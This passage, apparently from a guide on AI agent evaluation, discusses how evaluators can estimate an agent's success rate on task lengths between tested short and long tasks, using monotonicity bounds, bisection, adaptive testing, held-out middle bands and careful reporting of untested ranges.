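This is weak evidence that features other than length are unimportant. METR's tasks are nearly all software problems with automatic scoring, so they vary little in some of the ways that might matter most. Yes-or-no answers may also be too crude. But an evaluator who wants to adjust METR's curve for the features of a client's tasks has no established way to do so.

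These results conflict on whether one number can describe a task's difficulty. BRIDGE assumes that models differ only in overall ability, but Zhou and colleagues found that they also differ in their strengths. Llama-3.1-405B and a far smaller reasoning model had nearly the same overall accuracy, at 68 and 70 percent, but very large models generally did best on knowledge, while reasoning models had an advantage in logic and in identifying relevant information. A question can therefore be easier for one model and harder for another.

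The single rating in the table of predictors doesn't settle the dispute. GPT-4o gave that rating after reading a question, whereas BRIDGE uses much better information, the results of many models that attempted the question. One scale seems good enough for tracking the progress of models in general. Several ratings are more useful for deciding whether a client's 2-hour tasks resemble the tested ones, and an evaluator can make them before any model has attempted the tasks.

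### What 20 tests at 2 hours buy

Suppose the evaluator runs the agent with opposed ends on 20 different 2-hour tasks, and it passes 10. The table shows how the bounds from monotonicity change. The last two columns allow for sampling error, using exact 95 percent intervals for each group.

| Task length | Before | After | Before, with sampling error | After, with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
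| 8 minutes to 2 hours | 20–90% | 50–90% | 6–97% | 27–97% |
| 2 hours | 20–90% | 50% | 6–97% | 27–73% |
| 2 to 8 hours | 20–90% | 20–50% | 6–97% | 6–73% |

Ignoring sampling error, the bounds were 70 points wide everywhere, and they are now 40 points wide below 2 hours and 30 points wide above. The new results show how much of the 70-point fall in the agent's success rate between the ends happens on each side of 2 hours. If the agent had passed 18 of the 20 tasks, its rate would have stayed at 90 percent up to 2 hours, and all of the fall would have come after that.

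The client gets a direct answer about 2-hour tasks that no longer depends on assuming monotonicity. The interval of 27 to 73 percent is still wide. Narrowing it to about 10 points either side of the estimate would take nearly 100 tasks.

Testing the long end again would have been a poor use of the money. If the agent had attempted 20 more long tasks and passed 4, the lower limit would have risen only from 6 to 9 percent. The long tasks would also have cost more than two-hour tasks, because having one skilled person do each task takes about 226 hours for 20 tasks of 11.3 hours and about 40 hours for 20 two-hour tasks.

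For the agent with matching ends, the same 20 tests mainly check for a dip. If its true success rate at 2 hours is at least 90 percent, as the end results and monotonicity imply, the agent has about a 1 percent chance of passing 14 or fewer. If the rate has dropped to 60 percent, that chance is about 87 percent. Twenty tests are enough to find a deep dip at 2 hours, but they could easily miss a shallow one, or one only around 30 minutes.

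These calculations treat the 20 tasks as independent. An evaluator would learn much less from 20 similar tasks, like METR's cybersecurity contests. To avoid this, the evaluator could use ratings like ADeLe's to choose 2-hour tasks whose demands vary as much as those of the client's work.

### Closing in on the 50 percent point

An evaluator who wants the agent's time horizon can search for it by bisection. The gap runs from 8 minutes to 8 hours, and its midpoint, measured in doublings, is about 62 minutes. If the agent passes more than half the tasks of that length, monotonicity implies that its success rate crosses 50 percent above 62 minutes, so the next tests should be at about 2 hours 50 minutes. If it passes fewer than half, the crossing is below 62 minutes, and the next tests should be at about 22 minutes.

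Each round halves the number of doublings in which the crossing could lie. The gap starts at 5.9 doublings, so four rounds would narrow it to 0.37 and locate the horizon to within a factor of about 1.3.

Bisection can search the wrong half of the range because each round has only a few tests. If the logistic curve fitted to the two ends is right, the agent succeeds on 57 percent of 62-minute tasks, and the crossing is at 93 minutes. But the agent would still fail most of a set of 21 such tasks about a quarter of the time, and the evaluator would then look for the crossing below 62 minutes. The risk of this error is greatest near the crossing, where the search is meant to end.

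Adaptive testing is more forgiving, because it keeps all the results and updates an estimate of ability after each one. It then chooses the task that is expected to tell the evaluator most. Under a logistic curve with a known slope, the information from a task with success rate p is proportional to

p(1 − p).

A task provides the most information, 0.25 units, when the system's chance of success is 50 percent. It provides 0.09 units at 90 percent and 0.16 at 20 percent. The evaluator's 40 short tasks and 20 long ones provide 6.8 units in total, the same as about 27 tasks at the crossing. However, estimating the slope still requires some tests away from the crossing.

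Evaluators of language models have begun to use adaptive testing. Fluid Benchmarking (2025) chooses questions adaptively to get less noisy scores from fewer of them. Zhou and colleagues did not try adaptive testing with their ratings, and they note that a method based on those ratings would have to account for several scales at once.

Concentrating tests near the crossing can also leave a dip elsewhere undetected. If an agent with a 90-minute horizon does badly on 20-minute tasks, an adaptive test may never give it enough of those tasks to reveal the problem. An evaluator who suspects a dip could reasonably compromise by using three-quarters of the new tests near the crossing and spreading the rest over the gap.

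### Hiding a middle band

The most direct way to check a bracketing inference is to take agents that have already attempted tasks of every length, hide their results on the mid-length tasks, and see how well the results at both ends predict them. Gap splits do this for small neural networks.

The language model evaluations described so far use easier checks, in which cases about as difficult as those left out usually remain in the data. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, and Zhou and colleagues left out whole tasks and benchmarks. METR's revised suite has enough tasks at both ends of the difficulty range for a rough version of the harder check, which leaves out the middle.

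The evaluator can score the predictions with the same logarithmic penalty that METR uses to fit its curves, averaged over the tasks. Suppose the hidden results are the 10 passes in 20 two-hour tasks. The table gives the scores for predictions from curves that fit the two ends equally well. Lower scores are better.

| Prediction | Success rate at 2 hours | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 46% | 0.696 |
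| Cauchy curve | 54% | 0.696 |
| Straight line in doublings | 44% | 0.700 |
| Straight line in minutes | 78% | 0.881 |

The check is strong evidence against the straight line in minutes, since the results are about 37 times as probable under the straight line in doublings. It cannot distinguish among the other three curves. The logistic and Cauchy predictions get the same score because they are equally far from 50 percent.

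Repeating the check with 25 agents would help less than it seems to, because all of them would have attempted the same tasks. If the hidden tasks happened to be unusually hard, every agent would appear to have a dip. The evaluator should therefore repeat the check with different sets of hidden tasks where possible. The results would apply best to new agents whose training resembles that of the earlier ones.

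### What to report about an untested range

Evaluators should report which task lengths they tested and which they did not, because a smooth curve on a graph hides the difference. They should also report the number of distinct tasks and task families at each length, not just the number of attempts, and whether any of the lengths are guesses.

Any figure for the gap should appear together with the assumption behind it. For the agent with opposed ends, before anyone ran the 2-hour tests, a fair statement would be:

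The agent attempted 40 tasks of 2 to 8 minutes and 20 tasks of 8 to 16 hours, and none in between. If its success rate never rises as tasks get longer, its rate on 2-hour tasks is between 6 and 97 percent. No one has tested that assumption on tasks between 8 minutes and 8 hours long. Simple curves through the results give estimates of the 2-hour success rate from 44 to 78 percent.

A bare estimate of 46 percent would wrongly suggest that someone had measured the rate. The evaluator can make the estimate more useful by listing what the client's tasks require that the tested tasks did not, such as reading diagrams or searching hundreds of files. They can also name the tests that would help most and what each would cost.

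If the evaluator later runs those tests, they should publish the results beside the original range, even if the range was wrong. Other evaluators could then see how often such ranges contain the true rate, which they cannot learn from results at the two ends.
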